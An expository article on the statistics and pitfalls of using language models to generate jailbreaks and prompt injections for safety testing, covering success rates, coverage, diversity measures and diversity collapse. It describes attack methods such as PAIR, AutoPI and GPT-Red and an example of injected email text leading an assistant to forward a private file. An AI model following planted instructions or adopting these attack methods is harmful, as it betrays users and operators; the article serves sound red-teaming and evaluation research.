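# Risks of relying on LLM-generated adversarial prompts in safety testing

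## How language models are used to generate adversarial prompts

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its failures before others do. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, red-team their models before release, often with help from outside experts. They mainly use adversarial prompts, which are inputs written to make a model break its rules or the instructions of its operator (the company that runs the model as part of a product). People used to write nearly all of these prompts by hand, but language models now write many of them, so the value of a safety test increasingly depends on the prompts one model can write to attack another.

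A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt that a user employs to get content the model should refuse, such as help with a crime. In a prompt injection, the attacker is often a third party who hides instructions in text that an assistant reads, such as an email or web page. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes the resulting failure as a model following planted text as a command instead of processing it as data. For example, a user asks for a summary of the day's mail, and the assistant also forwards a private file to a stranger.

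Testers compare models, or one model with its successor, using an audit suite, which is a stored set of test prompts with rules for scoring the answers. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 behaviours that a model should refuse to exhibit, ranging from cybercrime to copyright violation, and one procedure for scoring them. It stores the harmful goals, and each attack method turns them into finished prompts, so testers can use the same list with attacks from any source. It sets aside 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing, and its rules forbid tuning an attack or a defence on the test behaviours.

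### Generator, target and judge

In automated red teaming, a language model called the generator writes an attack, the model under test (the target) responds, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. Testers can stop after one pass and count the successes, or feed the judge's score back to the generator to use in writing the next attack. An attack revised in response to the target's behavior is called an adaptive attack.

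The choice of judge depends on the type of failure. A simple text pattern can match a phone number in a reply. If the target is an agent, meaning a model that acts through other software, a program can check whether the agent's actions carried out the attacker's order. Harmful advice is harder to identify, so testers use a trained classifier, a second language model with a written scoring guide, or a person.

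The loop in this form dates to February 2022, when Perez, Huang and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to write test questions for a chatbot made from the same model. They gave Gopher the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and had it continue the list repeatedly until they had half a million distinct questions. A smaller classifier, which they had trained on an existing collection of hostile conversations, flagged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive, which gave 18,444 questions that had made the chatbot fail. Only about 2.3% of the questions were offensive themselves, so many of the failures were of a sort that an ordinary user might run into.

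The same replies could be checked for more than one kind of failure. The researchers searched them for runs of 13 or more consecutive words from Gopher's training data and found 1,709 replies that contained one. By giving the generator a different opening line, they also got replies containing phone numbers and email addresses, some of which belonged to real people.

The 3.7% figure is a poor guide to current models, because the Gopher chatbot's polite behaviour came mainly from a hand-written introductory text. Perez and colleagues also cautioned that a biased generator will favour some subjects over others, that a flawed classifier will overlook whole types of failure, and that their method should complement manual testing, not replace it.

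### Why the method spread

The original argument for using language models to generate adversarial prompts was that paid annotators are expensive. Perez and colleagues argued that this expense limited the number and variety of failures that testers found. The argument has grown stronger as models have multiplied, because a team that has spent weeks attacking one version has to start again with the next. Developers now also need attacks for training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes the company's automated red-teaming model, says the company built the model partly because human exercises cannot supply attacks in the volume and variety that training requires.

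Automation also spares people some unpleasant work. People who write and grade attacks by hand read abusive and even more disturbing text for hours at a time. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), which was released with 38,961 red-team attacks, carries a warning that its examples may upset readers. A generator and an automatic judge take over much of that reading, though somebody still has to check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

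By 2026 most published red-teaming work was automated. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming efforts and classed 190 as automated and 38 as manual. The count is incomplete because the review excluded several kinds of work, such as fixed jailbreak templates, and companies do not publish everything, but the imbalance is large.

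### Four ways to generate attacks

The simplest method is to give the generator an instruction that describes the harm testers are looking for and have it return a batch of attacks. Perez and colleagues needed only a one-sentence instruction and a few minutes to adjust it. Instructions have since become longer. Feffer and colleagues found that they typically assign the generator a role, such as an expert red teamer, give it a goal, and often assert that no ethical constraints apply to it.

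The wording of these instructions affects the result. Feffer and colleagues tested 45 versions of an instruction, collecting 100 attacks per version and running each attack against five target models, for 22,500 attempts in total. Instructions that included examples were associated with higher success rates, and those that defined the harm explicitly with lower ones. Short and long instructions both did better than medium-length ones. People therefore still influence the outcome of an automated test through the instructions they write, which many published reports do not disclose. Simply asking for attacks was not enough in this experiment, because the generator's first drafts did not work against these targets. The researchers had to add a search step before they could measure anything.

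Rewriting starts from seeds, which are existing prompts or examples. Perez and colleagues also did this, by showing the generator a few of their successful questions and asking for more like them. This raised the share of offensive replies and kept the variety of the questions about the same. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which people write the first prompts and a generator produces many more from them. A model can also supply the seeds. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) had one language model list specific examples of each harmful goal and ways of disguising a request, then combined these into tens of thousands of different instructions for the generator. A generator that makes only small changes will produce prompts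 similar to its seeds.

Search methods also use feedback from the target. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Feffer and colleagues used for their extra step, the generator revises its attack over several rounds based on the target's replies. AutoPI, a tool by Damianakis and Psounis, first has the generator write one injection for each of 132 techniques in a published catalogue, tailored to the scenario under test. It then revises the failed injections using a judge's comments. These methods don't require access to the target's internals, so testers can use them on commercial models that they reach only over the internet.

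Methods often combine search with rewriting. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) took seed prompts from vulnerability databases and academic papers, changed their wording, sentence structure or context, and kept the variants that scored higher with the judge or added variety. They report 47 validated failures in one target model, compared with 18 for fixed templates with the same query limit. Because the study tested only one model of modest size, it is better evidence that the combination works than of how much it helps in general.

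The method that takes the most computation is training the generator by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The generator writes an attack, the judge's score serves as the reward, and training makes high-scoring attacks more likely. Perez and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because a generator that maximises reward alone can end up repeating its single best attack. At the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of the chatbot's replies were offensive, but 78% of the generator's questions contained the same word, an early example of diversity collapse (discussed in later sections).

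Padmakumar and colleagues gave the lowest reward for output that contained no readable attack, a slightly higher one for a readable attack that failed, and a high one for success. After this training, a small generator of about eight billion parameters attacked more successfully, including on goals not seen in training. OpenAI trained GPT‑Red by self-play, in which the generator and a group of defending models learned at the same time. The generator earned a reward for each valid failure it caused. The defenders earned theirs for resisting the attack and still finishing the user's task, so they could not earn it by refusing everything. OpenAI says the training used computing power comparable to some of its largest training runs of this type, which few auditors could afford.

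A search needs no training beforehand, but it has to make repeated attempts on every new target. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that one AutoPI attempt takes 0.6 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2.9 to 14.5 seconds for three rival attackers, including any training. However, they developed AutoPI themselves, and a trained generator takes less time per attempt the more it is used, because its training time is spread over more attempts.

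### Attack success rate, per try and per goal

The usual measure of all this is the attack success rate. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a set of N prompts x₁ … x_N, all aimed at one harmful behaviour y:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here f(xᵢ) is the target's answer to the i-th prompt, and c is the judge's verdict, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The formula gives the success rate per try. Small procedural details can change this rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that, under the scoring methods of earlier papers, the limit on the length of the target's answers could change the rate by up to 30%, which made many published figures impossible to compare.

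An attacker who can try repeatedly cares whether any try succeeds. The success rate per goal is the share of test goals for which at least one attack works within a fixed number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. An attack that works 4% of the time therefore has about a 28% chance (1 − 0.96⁸) of succeeding at least once in eight tries.

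Two sets of published figures on prompt injection show that real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table compares the measured rates with those the formula would predict.

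| Target and source | Success in one try | Tries allowed | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Schneier on Security) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The most likely reason for the gap is that some goals are harder than others. Suppose that attacks succeed on 40% of tries for a tenth of the goals and never succeed for the rest. The average success rate per try is again 4%, but eight tries now succeed on only about 10% of the goals, and further tries add almost nothing. Adaptive attacks can have the opposite effect, because the generator can use each failure to improve later tries. The rate per try and the rate per goal are therefore not interchangeable, and a rate per goal means little without the number of tries.

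OpenAI reports that GPT‑Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in one test, and that GPT-5.6 Sol later failed on only 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts scenarios, the second counts attempts, and the sets of attacks differ. GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks from GPT‑Red, so the 0.05% figure measures its resistance to a familiar source of attacks.

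### What testers do with the prompts

Ganguli and colleagues said they used red teaming to discover harmful outputs, measure them and try to reduce them. Generated prompts now serve all three purposes, and the prompts have to meet different requirements for each.

When the goal is to find failures, one successful prompt is enough, and the success rate hardly matters. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its automated red teaming had found a new class of prompt injection against the agent in its Atlas browser, and the company shipped an update in response. Perez and colleagues traced one offensive joke to 546 copies in Gopher's training data, which a developer could then delete.

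Estimating how often a model fails is harder, because the rate depends on which prompts are tested. Perez and colleagues note that when no attack succeeds, testers have evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases they tested. Those cases come from the generator, and real attackers' prompts may differ from them. A fixed audit suite does not solve this problem, but it holds the goals and scoring constant, so a change in the rate reflects a change in the model or the attack method.

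Developers train a model to resist adversarial prompts by adding successful attacks to its training material and rewarding it for handling them properly. This requires many attacks, and they have to differ from one another if the model is to learn more than a few patterns. Good results on attacks used in training may not carry over to others, so developers need a held-out set of test prompts, kept out of all training, to check whether the training worked.

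Generated prompts can have a high success rate and still be unfit for these purposes. A generator may never produce some of the attacks that real attackers use, so the target may pass a test that doesn't cover its weak points. Much of the generator's output may be known attacks in new wording, which make the test larger but teach testers little. A stored suite loses its value when its prompts leak into the training data of the models it is used to assess, or when attackers adopt methods it doesn't include.

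## What coverage means and how it can be estimated

Attacks on a language model fall into strategy families, each built on a shared idea such as fictional framing or disguised wording. The success rate from a generated test is an average weighted by how often the generator produces each family. It equals the rate real attackers would achieve if they use the families in the same proportions, or if the target resists every family equally well, but testers can rarely count on either. They therefore also need to know the test's coverage, which is the share of the families available to real attackers that the test includes.

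### How the mix of attacks changes the result

The error can be large. In a hypothetical example, real attackers use four attack families, A to D, but the generator produces only A and B.

| Family | Success rate | Share of real attacks | Adds to true rate | Share of generated set | Adds to reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 40% | 0.4 points | 80% | 0.8 points |
| B | 2% | 30% | 0.6 points | 20% | 0.4 points |
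| C | 5% | 20% | 1.0 points | 0% | 0 |
| D | 40% | 10% | 4.0 points | 0% | 0 |
| Total | | 100% | 6.0% | 100% | 1.2% |

Both totals come from the same formula, R = Σ wᵢsᵢ, where wᵢ is the share of family i in the mix and sᵢ is its success rate. The generated test gives 1.2%, a fifth of the true rate, mainly because it leaves out family D, which accounts for two thirds of the successful real attacks. More prompts from this generator would measure the 1.2% more precisely but would not bring it closer to the true rate.

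The mismatch also distorts measures of progress. If training the target on generated attacks halves the success rates of A and B, the reported rate falls from 1.2% to 0.6%, but the true rate falls only from 6% to 5.5%.

Coverage depends on what testers count. The generated set contains 50% of the attack families, and those families make up 70% of real attacks but only 17% of successful ones (1.0 of the 6.0 points). The 17% figure matters most for safety, but it is the hardest to obtain because it requires success rates for families that nobody tested.

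If a set contains enough prompts from every family, testers can correct for a skewed mix by measuring each family's success rate and weighting it by the family's share of attacks instead of its share of generated prompts. If families are missing, testers can only set limits on the true rate. In the example, A and B contribute 1 percentage point, and the untested 30% of attacks could contribute from 0 to 30 points, so the true rate is between 1% and 31%.

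Even those limits assume that testers know the attackers' shares, and most don't. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that no large public collection of real attack traffic seems to exist. Kaur compared HarmBench and AdvBench, another widely used list of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries that people had typed to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another 3.1 to 3.5 times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is good evidence that the lists differ from ordinary use, as expected for lists of harmful requests, but it doesn't show how much they differ from real attacks. Kaur would prioritize collecting real attacks over building larger benchmarks.

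The attackers' mix also changes, because attackers tend to drop what fails and share what works. D would probably not stay at 10% for long. If every attacker switched to D, the success rate would rise to 40% with no change in the model.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability has a definite value only once testers have specified what counts as success, the distribution of harmful goals and the attacker's resources. Testers can conclude from two success rates which model is safer only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the tests measure them accurately.

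The goals in a test can be as unrepresentative as the strategies. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that an earlier study presented as violations of providers' usage policies. They judged that a helpful answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests about political activities. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. The earlier study reported success rates above 80% for these requests on two OpenAI models, which is weak evidence of danger if most of the requests were not clearly harmful. Their argument is about measurement, not about searching for individual failures.

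### What a test with no failures can establish

A test in which no attack succeeds puts an upper bound on the success rate, though the rate may still be above zero. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of no success in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no successes in 3,000 tries, the bound is about 0.1%.

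Most public test sets are much smaller. Kaur calculates that a clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about one in 174. A model with a true failure rate of one in a thousand would still get a clean result on a test that size 59% of the time.

The bound applies only to attacks from the generator used in the test. Suppose the developer in the example makes the target immune to A and B. All 3,000 generated attacks now fail, and the upper bound is 0.1%, but real attackers still succeed 5% of the time with C and D, which is 50 times the correctly calculated bound. As Kaur shows, a test in which every attack fails puts no upper limit on the real rate unless testers can justify some assumption linking the generator's mix of attacks to the real mix. The target could be vulnerable only to attacks that the generator almost never produces and real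 attackers use constantly.

Generated prompts often break the independence assumption as well. A generator may write 25 versions of one template, and a target that refuses one version will probably refuse most of the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 3,000 prompts carry about as much information as 880 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. Kaur treats this correction as a first approximation and recommends that published bounds use a statistical model of the clustering.

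Adaptive attacks reduce the number of trials much further. Kaur counts a hundred messages as one trial if the tester chose each one in light of the last reply. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no memory of the first. If 30 such trials all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the success rate per trial, no matter how many messages each contained.

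A few strong campaigns can still be more informative than a long list of weak prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, so one failed campaign shifts the odds toward "acceptable" by a factor of nine. If the campaign also succeeded 85% of the time against acceptable models, a failure would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Testers therefore need to know how often a generator succeeds against models with and without the flaw they are looking for, because a high attack success rate alone does not make it a good test.

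### Counting categories

The most direct way to measure coverage is to list the known kinds of attack and count how many a test includes. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) did this at the security company Palo Alto Networks. They used a language model to extract attacks from 932 research papers, sorted them into 507 types and arranged the types in a grid of 24 cells. The four rows are the attacker's aims: obtaining forbidden content, hijacking the system's tools, extracting private information and disrupting the service. The six columns are the defences an attack gets around, such as input filters or the model's safety training.

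Three major benchmarks together cover at most six of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench covers four, all in the row for forbidden content. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test prompt injection against agents, each cover the same other two. None of the three tests service disruption, although published attacks of this kind have increased the amount of text a model processes 46-fold.

The 25% figure depends heavily on what is counted. The six covered cells contain 409 of the taxonomy's 507 attack types, so the same benchmarks reach cells that hold 81% of known types. The 81% figure overstates coverage, because a single attack is enough to mark a cell as covered. For example, HarmBench's 18 attack methods count as covering four cells that contain 364 types. Another covered cell, the extraction of information through planted instructions, contains no types in the taxonomy, even though two benchmarks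 test it. Both percentages are correctly calculated, but a report that gave only one could make coverage seem either low or high.

Sorting attacks into types is uncertain. Iyer and colleagues found one well-known attack under 29 different names, which would inflate any count based on names. Counting their types could instead understate variety, because 60 of them are catch-alls that each contain at least ten distinct techniques, and the largest contains 126. When two people classified the same 115 attacks, they chose the same cell 86% of the time. A second language model agreed with the original choice of cell in 80.5% of 200 cases. A difference of one or two cells between test suites could easily come from labelling.

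A taxonomy built from publications also omits attacks that nobody has published. Iyer and colleagues partly addressed this by adding 106 attack types that had no example in the papers they used. They took these from other security literature or worked them out from possible threats. The denominator is still limited to attacks that researchers have thought of.

Counting is a better way to estimate coverage when there is a full list of what could be covered. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that searches for prompt injections against agents. The paper reports that the system reached 98.4% of the agents' tools and every place where an attacker could plant text, such as a mailbox or calendar. Developers know exactly which tools an agent has, so these percentages are based on a known total. However, they only measure where the attacks went, and an attacker can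 exploit the same mailbox in many ways.

Some coverage scores also depend on how vulnerable the target is, as well as on how good the test is. Wei and colleagues define coverage as the share of six risk categories in which at least one attack succeeds. A category without a success counts as uncovered whether the generator never tried it or the target resisted many good attempts, so any test of a perfectly safe model would have zero coverage. Testers can avoid this confusion by recording both attempts and successes in each category.

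### Entropy across families

A count gives a family with one prompt the same credit as a family with a thousand. Entropy is a measure of how evenly the prompts are spread:

H = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the share of the test set that belongs to family i. Dividing H by the logarithm of the number of families gives a score from 0, when every prompt belongs to the same family, to 1, when all families have equal shares. A related measure, the Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σ qᵢ², is the chance that two prompts picked at random with replacement belong to different families.

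These scores reveal repetition that a success rate can hide. Because a high success rate may come from exploiting one weakness repeatedly, He and colleagues added diversity and coverage measures to ASPIRE's evaluation. In the four-family example, normalised entropy is 0.92 for the real attacks and 0.36 for the generated set. The lower score correctly suggests that the generated set is missing something.

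But calculating the 0.36 requires knowing that there are four families. Testers who had seen only the generated set would divide by the logarithm of two and get 0.72. If they then balanced the set at 50% A and 50% B, they would get the maximum score of 1, even though C and D were still absent. Entropy also doesn't depend on which families are present. A set split evenly between C and D would have the same entropy as one split evenly between A and B, but its measured success rate would be 22.5% instead of 1.5%.

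A small addition can matter a great deal but barely change the score. If the generator shifted one percentage point of its prompts from family A to family D, normalised entropy would rise only from 0.36 to 0.40. But in a set of 3,000 prompts, that shift would supply 30 attempts from family D, about 12 of which would succeed. A few good attempts from each family are more useful for finding failures than an even spread across the families a generator already covers.

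### Distance between embeddings

Calculating entropy requires someone to assign each prompt to a family. Researchers often avoid that work by using a model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Prompts with similar meanings usually get similar embeddings, so researchers can measure the diversity of a set as the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of prompts.

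Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, used this measure to compare attack methods. OpenRT is an open-source framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that brings together 37 methods for attacking models with text and images. For n successful prompts with embeddings e₁ … e_n, it defines diversity as

D = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))

where the sum runs over all pairs and cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. Prompts with embeddings that point in the same direction have a distance of 0. The table gives the scores for some of the methods against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with their success rates on harmful goals from HarmBench.

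| Method | Type of attack | Diversity | Success on GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | Several models evolve attack programs | 0.820 | 99.0% |
| X-Teaming | Several models plan a conversation | 0.795 | 75.5% |
| PAIR | One model revises its prompt | 0.787 | 38.5% |
| AutoDAN | Genetic algorithm | 0.599 | 2.0% |
| GPTFuzzer | Mutation of existing prompts | 0.528 | 11.0% |
| Mousetrap | Nested logic and obfuscation | 0.174 | 97.5% |
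| CipherChat | Encoded text | 0.055 | 14.5% |
| JOOD | Transformed images | below 0.001 | 65.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a method's diversity does not always match its success rate. Mousetrap succeeded on almost every goal with prompts that closely resembled one another. TreeAttack, a search method that they place in the high-diversity group, succeeded on only 11% of goals. They recommend using diverse methods to discover weaknesses and narrow methods to exploit those already known. A generator may therefore succeed often by repeating one effective idea, or score high on diversity by producing many ineffective ones.

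The individual scores need some caution because at least some of them must come from a different set of prompts than the definition implies. The formula uses only successful prompts, but HADES, another image-based method, has a diversity score of 0.604 and a success rate of 0% on the same model. Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 0.5% of goals. The published rates move in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests about 200 goals, so that would be a single success, and a single prompt has no pairs to compare. JOOD's score may be near zero because the accompanying text stays the same while the image changes, which a text embedding would not register.

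More generally, distance between texts can reflect their subject instead of the strategy behind them. Two requests that use the same fictional framing, one about fraud and the other about drugs, may have distant embeddings. Wang and colleagues compare prompts across different harmful goals, so differences in subject count toward diversity. *PLAGUE* (2025), which describes a tool for multi-turn attacks, compares only attacks on the same goal. This removes most of the effect of subject, but the comparison leaves out goals where fewer than two attacks succeeded.

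Other researchers have changed what they embed or what they compare it with. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) subtracts the embedding of the most similar failed prompt from that of each successful prompt, to isolate the change that made the attack work, and measures the variety of the differences. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) divides a trained generator's diversity by that of the untrained version. This ratio is suitable for tracking diversity collapse, but a generator that began with a narrow range can keep a ratio of 1.

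None of these adjustments guarantees that distance between prompts reflects a difference in strategy. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that optimising for distance between embeddings need not produce variety in attack style or type of risk. When Wei and colleagues removed the requirement that their search cover all six risk categories, the number of categories in which it found failures fell from six to two. Its diversity score fell only from 0.81 to 0.78, and it still found 44 failures, compared with 47 before. The categories are types of failure rather than strategy families, but the experiment shows that a search can lose most of its coverage with little change in its diversity score or the number of failures it finds.

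An average over pairs is also poor at detecting rare attacks. In a set of 1,000 prompts, one prompt from a new family appears in only 999 of 499,500 pairs, or 0.2%, so its effect on the score would be too small to show after rounding. OpenAI relied on reading GPT‑Red's attacks to judge their diversity, and acknowledges that people may find classes of attack that the generator missed. Reading is slower and harder to reproduce than calculating a distance, but a reader can recognise one unfamiliar idea among a thousand prompts.

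### Estimating what nobody has found

Counts, entropy and distances describe only the attacks that testers already have. To estimate how many attacks they have missed, testers can use two methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed.

Good–Turing estimation uses the number of families that have appeared exactly once to estimate the chance that the next attack belongs to an unseen family. If n attacks contain f₁ such families, that chance is approximately f₁/n. For example, if testers sort 1,000 attacks from a generator into 12 families, four of which appear only once, the chance that the next attack belongs to a new family is about 0.4%. This works because a source that keeps producing one-off families probably has more to come, until all its families have appeared many times and it is close to exhausted.

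The Good–Turing estimate dates from the Second World War, when Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes. *STADS* (2018) applied it to fuzzing, in which a program bombards software with automatically generated inputs to make it fail. If no input has exposed an error so far, one that does would have to be of a new kind. The chance that the next input exposes an error is therefore at most the chance that it is of a new kind, which the Good–Turing method estimates. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes related estimators that project how many new kinds a longer run would find, which can help testers decide when to stop.

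Testers may have seen a family of attacks without having adequately tested a language model against it. An attack from family A in the example succeeds only 1% of the time, so 50 failed attempts would not show that the family is harmless. The estimate also depends on how finely testers sort the attacks. If they divided the same 1,000 prompts into 200 narrow types, of which 60 appeared once, the estimated chance of a new type would be 6% instead of 0.4%.

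Like the rule of three, the result applies only to the source of the sample. *STADS* limits its claim to errors within the fuzzer's search space. The generator that produces only A and B would soon have produced both many times, so f₁ and the estimated chance of a new family would both be zero. That estimate is correct for this generator, but it is not evidence that C and D do not exist. A low Good–Turing estimate is a good reason to switch to a different generator.

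Capture–recapture brings in a second source. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check how many of a second catch carry marks. In red teaming, two teams search separately for strategy families that work against the same target. If they find n₁ and n₂ families, with m in common, the estimated total is

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

Suppose one team finds 40 families and the other finds 30, with 10 in common. The first team has found a third of the second team's families, which suggests that it has found about a third of all families. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 10 = 120. Together the teams have found 60 different families, so about 60 remain.

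If the teams have 25 families in common instead, the estimated total falls to 40 × 30 / 25 = 48. They have found 45 between them, so only about three seem to be missing. But the estimate is correct only if each team's finds are independent of the other's. Suppose there are really 120 families, and both teams use similar generators that can produce only the same 48. Teams that find 40 and 30 of those 48 would share 25 on average, and the formula would return 48, which is the number of families the generators can produce and leaves out the other 72.

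Before automated red teaming became common, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warned that collaboration between red teams could similarly make their approaches too alike and create a false sense of security. Two generators trained on much the same text may produce similar prompts even without collaboration. The most useful comparison is therefore between sources that differ as much as possible, such as a generator and a group of experienced human attackers who have not seen its output.

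Even independent teams will find some families more easily than others, and the easy ones will dominate the overlap. This usually makes the estimated total too low. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found a similar unevenness in software testing. In the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the chance of rediscovery differs significantly between types of flaw, and more severe flaws, which earn larger rewards, were rediscovered more often. The estimate will instead be too high if the teams divide up the work. If one concentrates on disguised wording and the other on fictional framing, they might find only two families in common, and the formula would give a total of 600.

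*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes how a software company could use the method. One team reviews the code and leaves the flaws it finds unfixed, and then a second team tests the same code. The estimate is less useful if developers change the code quickly, and the same is true of a language model that its developer keeps updating. Both red teams have to attack the same version of the model, and the result may not apply to the next version.

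*Vulnerability Forecasting* also mentions a more direct check, which is to plant flaws and count how many the testers find. For a language model, a developer could train a copy to be vulnerable to 20 chosen families and run the generator against it. If the generator exposed 12 of them, it would have found 60% of a set whose size the developer knows. Kaur recommends a similar control, a reference model with a known flaw, and reports that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their attacks succeed against them. These checks are limited because people can plant only the kinds of weakness they have already thought of.

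## How generators narrow to a few kinds of attack

A generator's output can narrow to a few kinds of attack while its success rate holds or rises. This is called diversity collapse, and a team that tracks only the success rate will mistake it for progress. Training that rewards successful attacks can cause severe collapse, but generators without such training also repeat themselves.

### Why rewarding success narrows the output

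Suppose a generator writes equal numbers of attacks from two families, A and B. Attacks from A succeed 30% of the time and attacks from B 20%. Of every 100 attacks, 15 from A and 10 from B succeed. If developers retrain the generator to imitate its successes, it will write A 60% of the time in the next round. A then gets more tries, earns more of the successes and gains share again. After t rounds, the ratio of A to B is

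A : B = (0.30 / 0.20)ᵗ = 1.5ᵗ

After ten rounds, A makes up 98% of the output. The overall success rate has risen only from 25% to just under 30%, and the generator has almost stopped writing B, although a fifth of B's attacks would still succeed. Real training usually takes smaller steps, but in the same direction, as long as only success earns a reward.

The family that comes to dominate may not be the most effective one, because a family can earn a reward only if the generator happens to write it. Suppose the generator writes an attack from family D once in every 10,000 tries. A batch of 1,536 attacks, the size used in the Microsoft experiments described below, would contain none from D 86% of the time. Training also raises the share of families that have already worked, which makes D even rarer. The generator may all but stop producing D before it has tried it once, even if D would have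 succeeded every time.

Several recent studies train generators with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares attacks on the same goal with one another. The generator writes a group of attacks on one harmful goal, such as 16, and each earns a reward r of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Attack i then gets an advantage of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If eight of the 16 attacks succeed, each success has an advantage of 1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is nearly 4, so a lone early success strongly influences the generator, even if it was partly luck.

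This formula gives a success that copies ten others the same reward as one that uses a new idea. Because it compares each attack with the group average, training can also discourage a family of attacks that still works. For example, if 60% of a group succeeds, a family that succeeds 50% of the time has a negative average advantage, about −0.2.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used generators about the size of GPT-3.5 to attack GPT-4 Turbo, and scored the attacks' diversity by the distance between their embeddings. A generator that simply followed an instruction containing one example scored 0.24 for diversity but succeeded only 1% of the time. A generator trained only to succeed, apart from a penalty for long attacks, succeeded 96% of the time but scored 0.02 for diversity,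 meaning that its attacks were nearly identical.

### Narrowing without training

Seed prompts can limit a generator's range from the start. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou et al., 2025) plotted the embeddings of prompts from several seed-based methods on a two-dimensional map and found that they overlapped heavily with those of the seeds. Some overlap is unavoidable, because a rewritten attack keeps its seed's harmful goal even if it uses a different strategy.

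Diao and colleagues' method, AutoRed, avoids seed prompts by giving a generator descriptions of many different people and asking for harmful requests from each person's perspective. They trained a filter on results from six small target models to score each request from 0 to 6, and the generator revised those with low scores. The 820 requests with the top score succeeded 82% of the time against GPT-4o, compared with 75% for ReNeLLM, which rewrites seed prompts, and 6% to 30% for the other automated methods. The gap between AutoRed and ReNeLLM was wider against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 44% to 10%.

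These success rates are weak evidence that removing seeds helped, because the filter had already discarded AutoRed's weaker requests. CodeChameleon, which starts from seeds, succeeded 87% of the time against DeepSeek's model, compared with 84% for AutoRed. More importantly, a success rate does not measure variety, and filtering for success favours the same kinds of attack that rewarding success would. The descriptions of people are also a kind of seed. Language models wrote them from web text, and the range of the descriptions probably limits the range of the attacks.

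A large set of instructions can also contain only a few distinct ideas. Padmakumar and colleagues gave their generator tens of thousands of instructions, but these used only 20 disguises for each harmful goal. The trained generator tended to use the disguise named in its instruction.

Without seeds, a generator relies on its own default patterns. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports attacks by a generator that had not yet trained as an attacker and whose instructions suggested no strategies. In one run, 26% of its first 1,536 attacks opened with the same four words. The untrained generator also wrote similar requests for very different harmful goals. In another sample, the embeddings of attacks with different goals were only about 10% farther apart than those of attacks with the same goal.

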